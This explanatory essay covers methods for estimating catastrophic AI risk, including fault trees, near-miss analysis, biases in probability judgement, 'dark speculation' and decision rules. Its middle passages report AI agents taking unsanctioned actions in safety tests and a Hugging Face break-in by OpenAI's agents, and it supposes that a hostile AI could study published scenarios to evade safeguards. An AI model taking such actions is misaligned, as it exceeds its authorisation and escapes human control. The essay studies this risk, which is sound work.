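The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. Doubts about an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion should generally raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher, while doubts about an argument that catastrophe is almost certain should lower it.

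AI risk estimates are rarely as low as one in a billion, but the arguments behind them are much weaker than those in physics. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, is 5 percent. If there is an even chance that his argument leaves out something important, the combined estimate depends on what the risk would be in that case. Using two invented figures, a risk of 0.1 percent would make the combined estimate about 2.6 percent, and a risk of 20 percent would make it 12.5 percent. Refining his six premises cannot show which is closer to the truth.

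### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The most famous calculation of this kind came before the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to keep the reaction going around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe quickly concluded that this would not happen. The first test went ahead in July 1945.

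In a report dated 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that nitrogen fusion would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always greater, so a fire would go out. But they also called for more work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

There is no good evidence that anyone calculated the chance of ignition as three in a million, though the figure is often attributed to the project's scientists. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe later rejected the figure and maintained that ignition was impossible. The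 1946 report contains no such probability.

The argument could still have been wrong, so the risk in 1945 was not necessarily zero. To use invented numbers, if the argument had a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, and ignition had a 0.1 percent chance if it was, the risk would have been three in a million after all. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so the expected loss would have been roughly 7,000 lives. Castle Bravo shows that weapons designers could miss an important nuclear reaction, though a missed reaction in the air would also have had to overcome the radiation losses.

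Governments have set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere without igniting it, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the 3/n rule, it rules out only a risk above about 0.6 percent per explosion, and even that bound is too strong, because nobody would be alive to record a failure. The main evidence that the atmosphere won't ignite is the physics, which many people have since been able to check.

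### The reactor study and what happened next

Reactor accidents are rare, but they happen often enough to test a model. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of disaster in a complex machine. It estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The study also changed ideas about the main dangers. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 involved the sort of combination the study had warned about. A reactor lost its normal water supply, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

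In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the study's method but concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its probability estimates. The panel couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low.

Later experience suggests that 1 in 20,000 was too low for the world's reactors as a whole. By 2011 they had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about 0.7 core-melt accidents. Cores had melted in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate had applied to all reactors, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 3 percent. This is not quite a fair test, because the study examined two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

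Fukushima also shows why counting accidents can mislead. Three reactors melted down there because a single tsunami disabled cooling systems across the site. A model that treated the three meltdowns as independent would have made that outcome look almost impossible.

It is encouraging for AI that a model can identify important weaknesses even if its overall estimate is wrong. But the analysts' estimate was unreliable even though they had plant drawings and component records to work from, which is discouraging.

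### Learning from near misses

Analysts can use a near miss to test part of a pathway without waiting for the final outcome. The American nuclear regulator has done this systematically since 1979. After an incident at a reactor, its analysts enter the failures into the plant's event tree and calculate how likely the remaining barriers were to fail too. An incident that left a 1 in 100 chance of a melted core is a much more serious warning than one that left a 1 in 100,000 chance, even if neither hurt anyone.

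The AI incidents of 2026 could be analysed in a similar way. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent margin from about 4 to 15 percent. The test conditions made such actions more likely, so the margin applies to more runs of the same test, not to ordinary use.

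An analyst would need at least three other quantities to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from this figure. The two sets of assumptions below are invented, except for the 8.2 percent.

| Quantity | Lower assumption | Higher assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs that resemble the test | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Unsanctioned action in such a run | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| The action does serious harm outside the system | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
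| That harm grows into a catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of catastrophe in 100 million runs | Less than 1 in a million | 56% |

The incident rate is 8.2 percent in both columns. Treating that figure as a measure of catastrophic risk assumes that every barrier after the first will fail, while dismissing it because nobody was hurt assumes that those barriers will always hold.

The July break-in at Hugging Face went further along the pathway, because OpenAI's agents reached the systems of a real company that had no part in the test. It showed that the barriers between the test and the outside world could fail. Suppose an analyst had been equally unsure whether such barriers fail in 1 test in 1,000 or 1 in 50, and then saw at least one failure in 100 tests. That result has a 9.5 percent chance in the first case and an 87 percent chance in the second, so the analyst should now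 be about 90 percent sure of the higher rate. (These figures are invented too.)

People's success in dealing with those agents is weaker evidence about the later barriers because, as Christiano noted, the agents did not treat humans as obstacles.

Trends in the number of incidents are also hard to interpret. A rise may mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that companies report incidents more honestly. Developers usually change their systems after an incident, so the record of it describes an earlier version. Jackson and colleagues say that near misses in AI are poorly documented, and participants at their workshop worried that developers publicise good results more than failures. Some participants pointed to the reporting system that NASA runs for American aviation, which arose because companies hesitated to give data directly to their regulator.

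An incident can also show that an assumption no longer holds. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing every assumption in a risk model, with the evidence for it, so that analysts know what to revise. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, SaferAI would have good reason to revisit its choice to model only human attackers.

### Testing parts of a model

Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters. If a model of AI-enabled cybercrime covers both $1 million thefts and $20 billion attacks, its predictions about the thefts can soon be checked. Accurate predictions would give some reason to trust the model's account of how attackers behave, but the largest attacks could still follow a different pattern. The grading of *AI 2027* and the resolved expert forecasts have the same limitation.

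Experiments can test individual steps in a risk model. In some studies, researchers give novices unrestricted access to an AI model, set them a hacking task, and measure how much the AI helps. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the results with the corresponding estimate in the risk model before adding them to the risk model. If experts had said that AI would double novices' success and the experiment found no change, the analysts would know which estimate to correct.

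Sensitivity analysis shows which steps most need that attention. The analyst varies one input across its plausible range, keeps the others fixed, and sees how much the answer changes. In the example based on the UK tests, the incident rate could vary by a factor of less than four, while each of the three other quantities could vary by a factor of 100, which together create a millionfold range. Running the same test another 1,000 times would make the incident rate more precise but leave almost all the uncertainty in place. Finding out how often ordinary use resembles the test would be far more useful.

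Changing one input at a time can miss combinations, such as a cause that disables two barriers at once, so analysts should also change related inputs together. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. A stable order shows that a model is consistent, but the model could still be wrong because every version could omit the same step.

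### Comparing models and looking for gaps

Comparing different models can expose mistakes that changing one model's inputs would not. Suppose one model estimates the yearly losses from a type of attack at $40 million and another at $400 million, but in both, better monitoring prevents more harm than extra staff training. A company could reasonably choose monitoring first, though it still wouldn't know how much to spend. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement about which measure works best may matter more than an accurate total.

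Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share data, experts or assumptions. If two models both assume that the attacker is human, they will agree about attacks by humans and both miss attacks by AI agents. The same condition applied to the safety arguments for particle accelerators, where a second argument helped only if it could still hold if the first failed.

Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. No model has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so choosing the weights would require another judgement. If two equally trusted models gave risks of 0.1 and 10 percent, their average would be about 5 percent, which neither model produced. A policymaker would learn more from seeing both results and the assumption that makes them differ.

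A collection of models can also leave out whole pathways. Workshop participants thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. If an analyst's ten scenarios add up to a 2 percent risk but account for only half of the total risk, the true figure is 4 percent. But the estimate could still be too high if the analyst overestimated the risk of each scenario or counted the same disaster more than once.

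To estimate roughly how many pathways they have missed, analysts can borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams list pathways separately. Suppose each team finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is then (20 × 20) / 10, or 40. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 are missing. But teams that have read the same papers will overlap more, which makes their lists look more complete than they are. The method also doesn't estimate how likely the missing pathways are.

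A lower bound is still useful for some decisions. Suppose a government had set a threshold of 1 percent for the total risk it would tolerate. If the known scenarios reliably added up to 2 percent, the system would exceed the threshold regardless of any missing scenarios. If they added up to 0.5 percent, the government would need some reason to believe that the missing scenarios contributed less than another 0.5 percent before it could conclude that the system was safe enough.

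## How can analysts avoid both alarm and complacency?

Even a carefully checked model depends on people to supply many of its numbers and choose its scenarios. Psychologists have found that people make predictable mistakes in both tasks. Some of these mistakes make a disaster seem too likely and others make it seem too unlikely, so an analyst can't correct for them just by becoming more worried or more relaxed.

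### Why detail and lists change estimates

Two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people often break this rule when the extra detail makes a better story. They asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second option was chosen by 58 percent, apparently because age helps to explain a heart attack. In another group, who were asked about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, only 29 percent made the mistake.

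Expertise did little to prevent this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank the symptoms a patient was likely to have. On average, 91 percent wrongly ranked a typical symptom combined with a very unusual one as more likely than the unusual one alone. When another 24 doctors discussed the same mistake in their own answers, none defended it and most seemed dismayed.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a version of the experiment that used forecasts. One group estimated the chance that two countries would suspend diplomatic relations, and another estimated the chance of both an invasion and a suspension. The second group gave higher estimates for the more detailed event. Each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the first to mean a suspension without an invasion.

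Writers of AI scenarios deliberately supply specific causes for the events they describe. In an invented example, a reader might give a 1 percent chance to "an AI system blacks out several countries" and 2 percent to "an intruder deceives an AI system, which blacks out several countries". Asking about the general event first would expose the error, because the specific event is one way it could happen and so cannot be more likely.

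Lists have a related effect. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people judge an event more likely when someone lists the different ways it could happen, and less likely when someone lists the alternatives. In one experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches assessed a fictional missing-person case. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person had left than those who first broke down the possibility that the person was still inside. Most of the men also gave the separate scenarios probabilities that added up to more than their estimate for the whole.

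An analyst who lists ten ways AI could escape control, but leaves "people keep control" as a single line, will therefore probably push estimates of the risk up, while listing ten safeguards instead will probably push them down. But the effect can reverse when the listed items are far-fetched. In another experiment, students thought "death from a natural cause" was more probable than the same category broken down into unlikely causes. A list of outlandish takeover stories could likewise worry people less than a plain statement of the danger.

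### Why size and novelty get too little weight

People also respond weakly to how large a loss is. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked 4,800 Americans to rate, from 1 to 10, how significant various effects of AI would be if they occurred. Existential risks scored about the same as immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The scale partly explains this, since someone who gives biased hiring an 8 cannot rate extinction a thousand times higher. Many official risk registers have the same limitation because their scales are just as short.

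Judgements of frequency are compressed in a similar way. *Judged frequency of lethal events* found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. They also exaggerate some causes that are memorable or that they hear about disproportionately often. The same person could therefore overestimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and fail to grasp how bad it would be, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

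A third mistake is to treat the worst event on record as the worst that could happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call this the Lucretius problem in *Dark Speculation*, a name they take from Nassim Taleb. Suppose a town has 50 years of flood records and the conditions never change. There is an even chance that the next 50 years will bring a worse flood than any on record, because the worst flood of all 100 years is equally likely to fall in either half. The record for advanced AI is only a few years long, and the systems keep changing.

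Carpenter and colleagues did not run an experiment on this. The superforecasters' very low estimate for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad may be an example, but it was a single question about a technical achievement and doesn't show that forecasters also underestimate unprecedented harms.

### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want analysts to imagine far more disasters without believing all of them. They call the process "dark speculation" and divide the work between different groups:

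1. An agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for disasters that have happened, and gives decision-makers a summary.
4. The agency publishes the account and the estimates, then writes a new one.

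Insurers that cover terrorism already do part of this. The American government requires them to estimate their losses from imagined attacks. In its 2024 exercise, a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind, and insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs.

But the exercise estimated the attack's cost and not its likelihood, so it is a precedent for only half of the underwriters' job. Nobody can check the estimates either, because no such attack has taken place.

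To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues use a random-jump model. Losses have a steady trend, small random ups and downs, and occasional sudden jumps. The process ignores the first two and concentrates on the jumps. These arrive at random at a constant average rate, so a quiet decade makes one neither more nor less likely the following year. The expected yearly loss from each type of disaster is the average number of jumps per year multiplied by the average loss per jump, as in these invented figures:

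| Type of disaster | Average number per year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has already happened | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Imagined disaster A | 0.01 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Imagined disaster B | 0.001 | $500 billion | $500 million |

The total is $800 million a year, but an analyst who used only past events would report $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow that such an analyst might still notice some of the imagined risk. If the analyst picked up a fifth of it, the estimate would be $240 million, which is still $560 million too low.

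In this comparison, Carpenter and colleagues include errors in the estimated losses but assume that the underwriters are right on average. If the underwriters overestimated the frequency of disaster B by a factor of ten, their total would be $5.3 billion, and the analyst who hardly speculated would be much closer to the truth.

The total also leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident about the possibilities that remain.

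### When separation curbs alarm

The main argument for using two groups is that the underwriters, who had no part in writing the scenario, can more easily give it a very low frequency. A team that has spent weeks describing the end of the world may find it hard to call its own scenario nearly impossible.

Separating the writers from the underwriters fails if the underwriters are just as anxious. One exaggerated story could then push the total high enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to average it with. Carpenter and colleagues accept that, in that case, someone who ignored the exercise might do better.

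They also give a condition for separation to improve the estimate. As a story becomes more catastrophic, the underwriters must reduce its frequency by enough to outweigh what the larger loss would otherwise add to the average. (The printed inequality can't be taken literally, because it requires a quantity defined as negative to exceed a positive one, but the explanation beside it makes the meaning clear.)

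Suppose the agency has averaged ten rounds of estimates, and the writers make the tenth story more dramatic, so that the loss rises from $50 billion to $500 billion. If the underwriters leave the frequency at 1 in 100 a year, the story's expected loss rises from $500 million to $5 billion, which adds $450 million to the average. They would have to lower the frequency to 1 in 1,000 to cancel the increase. (These figures are invented too.)

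Lowering the estimate improves it only if the true frequency is low enough. Carpenter and colleagues consider a story whose real frequency is close to zero, so scepticism makes the estimate more accurate. If the larger disaster really had a 1 in 100 chance each year, the same scepticism would leave out 90 percent of the risk. They assume that underwriters can tell these two cases apart and do not model where that ability comes from.

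The underwriters would also be reading a detailed story, which is what misled the doctors. Carpenter and colleagues favour rich narratives because they show how a disaster unfolds and where someone could stop it. This makes them useful for estimating losses and finding barriers, but the detail makes frequency harder to judge. The chance of a bomb going off at a particular corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. Decision-makers need the frequency of all attacks of that kind, and two underwriters may disagree about which attacks to include. It would be safer for the writers to define the class of events first, and for the underwriters to estimate its frequency before they read the story.

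All of this is still theory. Carpenter and colleagues have not tried the process on AI, and they write that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful. A fair trial could start with disasters common enough for estimates to be checked, such as large cyberattacks. Researchers could give some underwriters a full narrative and others a one-line description, then compare both sets of estimates with what happened.

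### Are these scenarios science fiction?

Some critics think that the stories deserve much less attention. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who also sits on a council that advises OpenAI on risk, told reporters that arguments for AI doomsday "just don't really hold water". He called them "sci-fi" and said that AI companies are tempted to use them because they help with recruitment, according to the Los Angeles Times.

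Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more systematic case. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed what such a future would require, including chips, data centres, investment and political support. Many papers treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. Some went from discussing today's systems to discussing "artificial general intelligence" without defining the term properly or explaining how one would lead to the other.

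Bareis and colleagues, like Shendruk, think that calculated probabilities give undeserved authority to the people who produce them. They add that claiming some measure would cut the risk by a certain percentage amounts to demanding action. They also think that talk of uncontrollable AI brings large technology companies attention and a higher market value. They suggest asking whether the people who wrote a scenario, or their employers, have a financial or political interest in it.

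It is sensible to ask who gains from a scenario, but the answer can't show whether the scenario is right. AI companies may gain from making their products sound powerful, but they also gain from persuading customers and regulators that the products are safe. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns, had no obvious reason to help it recruit. A company's interest is a good reason to discount its estimates until outsiders can check them, but not to reject the same argument from someone who doesn't share that interest.

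The complaint about missing conditions is stronger, because analysts can act on it. If a scenario needs a data centre ten times larger than any that exists, they can find out whether anyone is building one and where the electricity would come from. The answers may make the scenario look less likely or more imminent. Some scenarios already include such limits. *AI 2027* tracks computing power and relations between governments, but it appeared after Bareis and colleagues had done their search and was not peer-reviewed. They acknowledge that the two databases they searched don't cover every scientific view, and that critics of these futures seem to publish elsewhere.

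The break-in at Hugging Face has also made "science fiction" a less useful label, at least for the early steps of a takeover. Critics and supporters would do better to argue about particular steps than about whether the whole scenario is science fiction.

Bareis and colleagues object to basing policy on speculation with weak premises, but they do not want to ban speculation, which they think can free people from habitual ways of thinking. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a similar complaint in the journal *Nature*, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention.

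### Do stories about extinction distract people?

The *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. An academic quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar but milder point, that vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to discuss but not necessarily where the greatest risk lies.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether stories about AI's existential risks make people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then answered questions about what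 AI might do.

The headlines about existential risk did change minds about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised people's belief that AI could cause such outcomes by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Effect of the existential-risk headlines on views of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
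|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

The −0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four would be expected to look significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance alone, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, the −0.42 narrowly missed significance, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. Only the +0.18 clearly remained significant, and it is in the opposite direction. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

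This is good evidence against the simple claim that a frightening headline makes people worry less about other problems. But participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of coverage. Institutions may also behave differently from individuals, because a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to both extinction risk and biased hiring software, even though a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show how funding, expertise and regulators' attention are affected. Researchers could study that by following budgets and parliamentary hearings over several years.

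Alarming stories may also prompt less public action than analysts hope. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not led to sustained public action, partly because people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more readily when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. An analyst who wants public support therefore has a reason to explain the nearer harms on a pathway as well as its extreme outcome. This would be misleading only if the analyst treated worry about the nearer harms as evidence of the later ones.

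### Warning people without helping attackers

Both attackers and defenders can learn from a detailed scenario. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that malicious readers might learn from dark speculation or set up a similar process of their own, yet under their procedure the agency publishes every narrative. Publication allows other analysts to find mistakes and people who run hospitals or power grids to prepare.

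Most readers don't need the dangerous details, so the conflict is smaller than it first appears. To estimate losses in Atlanta, insurers had to know which area was contaminated, but not how the attackers got the material. Decision-makers need to know the likely frequency of an attack, the losses it would cause and the barriers that could prevent it. An agency can publish those and leave out any step that would make an attack easier.

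Sometimes the same details are both useful and dangerous. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked a request for help with research on making a virus more harmful. The company acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines. In cases like this, a small group of specialists could review the full scenario in private.

Carpenter and colleagues point out that an AI system with harmful goals could also study the published scenarios and choose an action that nobody had prepared for. They suggest keeping some scenarios private for that reason, but admit that this would make it harder to pool knowledge. Secrecy would also make exaggeration harder to catch. If a company says that a secret scenario justifies a new law, at least some of the scenario's reviewers should have no stake in the company.

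### Working rules

Analysts can guard against most of these errors with a few habits:

- Estimate the general event before reading a detailed story about it. The estimate for the story must then be lower.
- List the ways a disaster could be prevented in as much detail as the ways it could happen, and check that the parts don't add up to more than the whole.
- State the size of the loss in deaths or money, separately from its probability, and don't rely on a score out of 10.
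- Include the possibility of something worse than anything on record.
- Have different people write the scenarios and estimate their frequency, and say who pays both groups.
- Give a range, the assumptions behind it, and the evidence that would change it.
- Before publishing, ask a specialist which details would help an attacker, and remove them.

An estimate that followed these rules might read like this, with invented figures: "We estimate a 0.1 to 2 percent chance that an error by an AI system will leave 50 million people without power for a week before the end of 2035. We assume that at least five large grids will rely on such systems and that engineers will still be able to run the grids by hand. We would halve the upper figure if a full-scale drill restored power within a day, and double it if tests showed that an intruder could disable the automatic cut-out."

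## How should a small, uncertain chance of a vast loss affect decisions?

Someone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard may not need to know the probability of the disaster. Suppose the safeguard costs $10 billion a year and the disaster would cost $10 trillion. On average, the safeguard pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by more than:

$10 billion / $10 trillion = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

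This is a break-even calculation. It replaces "what is the probability?" with "could the reduction plausibly be that large?" (The costs are invented.)

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Share of the risk the safeguard must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | More than all of it |
| 0.2% | Half |
| 1% | A tenth |
| 5% | A fiftieth |

Someone who puts the yearly chance at 0.05 percent should reject the safeguard even if it works perfectly. At 0.2 percent, the decision depends on how well it works. A fault tree can help, because a safeguard can't remove more risk than passes through the branch it blocks. If theft of AI models accounts for a fifth of the risk, better security can remove at most that fifth.

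A safeguard's cost should include the benefits it prevents. If the safeguard also held back products worth $40 billion a year, it would have to cut the yearly chance of disaster by 0.5 percentage points to break even. The required cut also depends on the size of the loss. For a $100 trillion disaster, the original safeguard would need to cut the yearly chance by only 0.01 percentage points.

### When the largest losses decide the answer

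For some risks, nobody can say how large a loss to put into the calculation. Suppose a $10 billion accident happens once in ten years, which makes an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The columns below show what larger accidents add, depending on how much rarer each tenfold increase in size is. (The figures are invented, in billions of dollars a year.)

| Size of loss | 100 times rarer | 10 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
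|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| $10 trillion | 0.001 | 1 | 8 |
| $100 trillion | 0.0001 | 1 | 16 |
| Total | 1.1 | 5 | 31 |

An analyst can ignore the giant accidents in the first column, but in the last column the biggest accident makes up half the total, and adding a still bigger one would double the total again. An analyst could not tell from a few years of records which column is right, because even in the last column a $100 billion accident happens only once in 50 years.

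In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2008) argued that analysts remain unsure of the shape of the probability distribution even after learning from the data, and that this uncertainty fattens its tail. According to his "dismal theorem", if the tail is fat enough and harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite. Cost-benefit analysis then breaks down, because any policy that shrinks an infinite loss seems worth any price. Economists usually discount future losses, but Weitzman concluded that the effect of fat tails could easily outweigh that of discounting.

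In a draft paper, Nordhaus (2010), another leading climate economist, stresses that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. A thinner tail or a ceiling on the possible harm makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

The basic ideas still hold if the possible loss has an upper limit. If an analyst counts only people now alive and values each life at $10 million, extinction would cost about $80,000 trillion. That is finite, but a 0.1 percent chance of it is still an expected loss of $80 trillion. The answer then depends mostly on the value of a life and the probability of the worst outcome, the two inputs analysts know least about.

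It is unknown whether AI losses have a tail like this. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) offers a toy model in which some property of an AI system, such as its computing power, drifts past a critical point and losses suddenly jump. The model contains no data, and its assumptions conflict. It first assumes that losses become unlimited at the critical point, then uses a formula in which they grow gradually from zero beyond it. Only the first assumption produces a heavy tail whatever the shape of the drift.

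### Would tiny probabilities justify anything?

A swindler can exploit anyone who lets vast stakes outweigh small probabilities. Suppose a stranger asks a passer-by for $100 and promises to save a billion billion lives by magic. If the passer-by thinks there is one chance in a million billion that this is true, the expected benefit is still 1,000 lives, so paying seems worthwhile. If the passer-by becomes more doubtful, the stranger can promise to save more people. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God.

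Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by should keep the money, but they disagree about why:

- **Bigger promises are less believable.** It costs the stranger nothing to name a larger number. If the probability falls at least as fast as the number rises, a bigger promise gains nothing. It is hard to prove that the probability always falls that fast.
- **Value has a ceiling.** If no outcome can be worth more than some fixed amount, the stranger eventually runs out of things to promise. But near the ceiling, saving another billion people counts for almost nothing.
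- **Some probabilities are too small to count.** A cut-off such as 1 in a million would end the conversation. But a danger with a 1 in 2 million chance each day would also fall below it, even though the chance over 20 years is about 1 in 270. The cut-off has to apply to the whole risk and not to slices of it.
- **Opposite stories cancel out.** Paying the stranger might just as easily cause a billion billion deaths, and no evidence favours either story.

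None of these replies justifies ignoring a probability of several percent. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than that. A 5 percent risk also doesn't need astronomical stakes to matter. Some people, known as longtermists, argue for preventing extinction because trillions of people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments can't use it to guide policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

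Expert panels' median estimates for AI catastrophes vary greatly with the event and the date, but even 0.08 percent, or about 1 in 1,250, is far higher than the stranger's odds in Pascal's mugging. The same problem can still arise if a campaigner concedes that a project would cut a 5 percent risk by only one part in a trillion, but justifies the project by the number of future people at stake. The break-even test depends on the size of the reduction, so a large starting risk doesn't justify a project that barely changes it.

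### Four rules that disagree

Multiplying losses by probabilities is only one way to choose between policies. The table below uses invented figures for the net benefit of four policies, in trillions of dollars, in three possible futures. Regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result any policy achieves in the same future. A result of 30 or more counts as acceptable.

| Policy | AI is safe (80%) | AI has flaws that tests can find (15%) | AI is severely dangerous (5%) | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret | Acceptable futures |
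|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | −20 | −200 | **67** | −200 | 200 | 1 |
| Staged release | 80 | 40 | −120 | 64 | −120 | 120 | **2** |
| Strict licensing | 50 | 25 | −50 | 41 | −50 | **50** | 1 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 100 | 0 |

Each rule leads to a different policy. **Highest expected value** narrowly favours full speed. It would favour staged release if the chance of severe danger rose by three percentage points, to above 8 percent, and the chance of the safe future fell by the same amount. Experts disagree by far more than that, so the result may depend mainly on which estimate the analyst starts with.

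The **best worst case** rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities and favours halting AI development. It would favour a halt even if the chance of severe danger were one in a billion, which is hard to defend. This result also assumes that halting is safe, although people would still face pandemics and wars that AI might have helped to prevent.

**Least regret** favours licensing, which is never more than 50 worse than the best choice. Its weakness is that adding an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose someone adds a reckless policy worth 200 if AI is safe and −500 if it is severely dangerous. The largest regret from licensing rises to 150, while the largest regret from staged release stays at 120, so the rule now favours staged release.

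A rule that seeks **acceptable results across most futures** also favours staged release. This is the idea behind robust decision making, which Lempert and others developed at RAND. Counting futures can hide how terrible the exceptions are, so practitioners also look for the conditions in which a policy fails and try to repair it. Here they might add a promise to halt if early stages reveal severe danger. If the repaired policy scored 75, 35 and −20, its expected value would still be about 64, close to that of full speed, and its largest regret would fall to 25, below that of licensing. Finding such a policy is worth more than settling which rule is best, but this one works only if the early stages reveal the danger in time.

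### Limits on tolerable risk

Regulators of dangerous industries often avoid this choice by setting a tolerability threshold, a level of risk above which they judge an activity unacceptable. Murray and colleagues convert the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours to one per 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours works for aviation because each failure can kill only the people on board and some on the ground. If 10 million AI agents worked around the clock, they would run for about 88 billion hours a year, so the same limit would allow about 88 catastrophic failures a year.

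A fairer comparison would use expected deaths. An aircraft carrying 200 people meets the limit if it causes no more than 200 expected deaths per billion hours. To match that rate, the 10 million agents could have at most about a 1 in 460,000 chance per year of killing all 8 billion people. By the 3/n rule, developers would need more than a million years of failure-free testing at that scale to confirm this. Aviation engineers can instead combine failure rates for parts they have tested separately, which AI developers cannot do.

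A proposal by the AI Futures Project, described in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), sets a much looser limit. Its example is a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors judging compliance. A company at that cap for a year would create a risk of about 11 percent, and three such companies would create a total risk of about 30 percent if their risks were independent. The cap looks less strange next to the project's illustrative estimate of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. But nobody knows how to measure the monthly risk that the assessors would have to judge, and two competent assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

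### What delay costs

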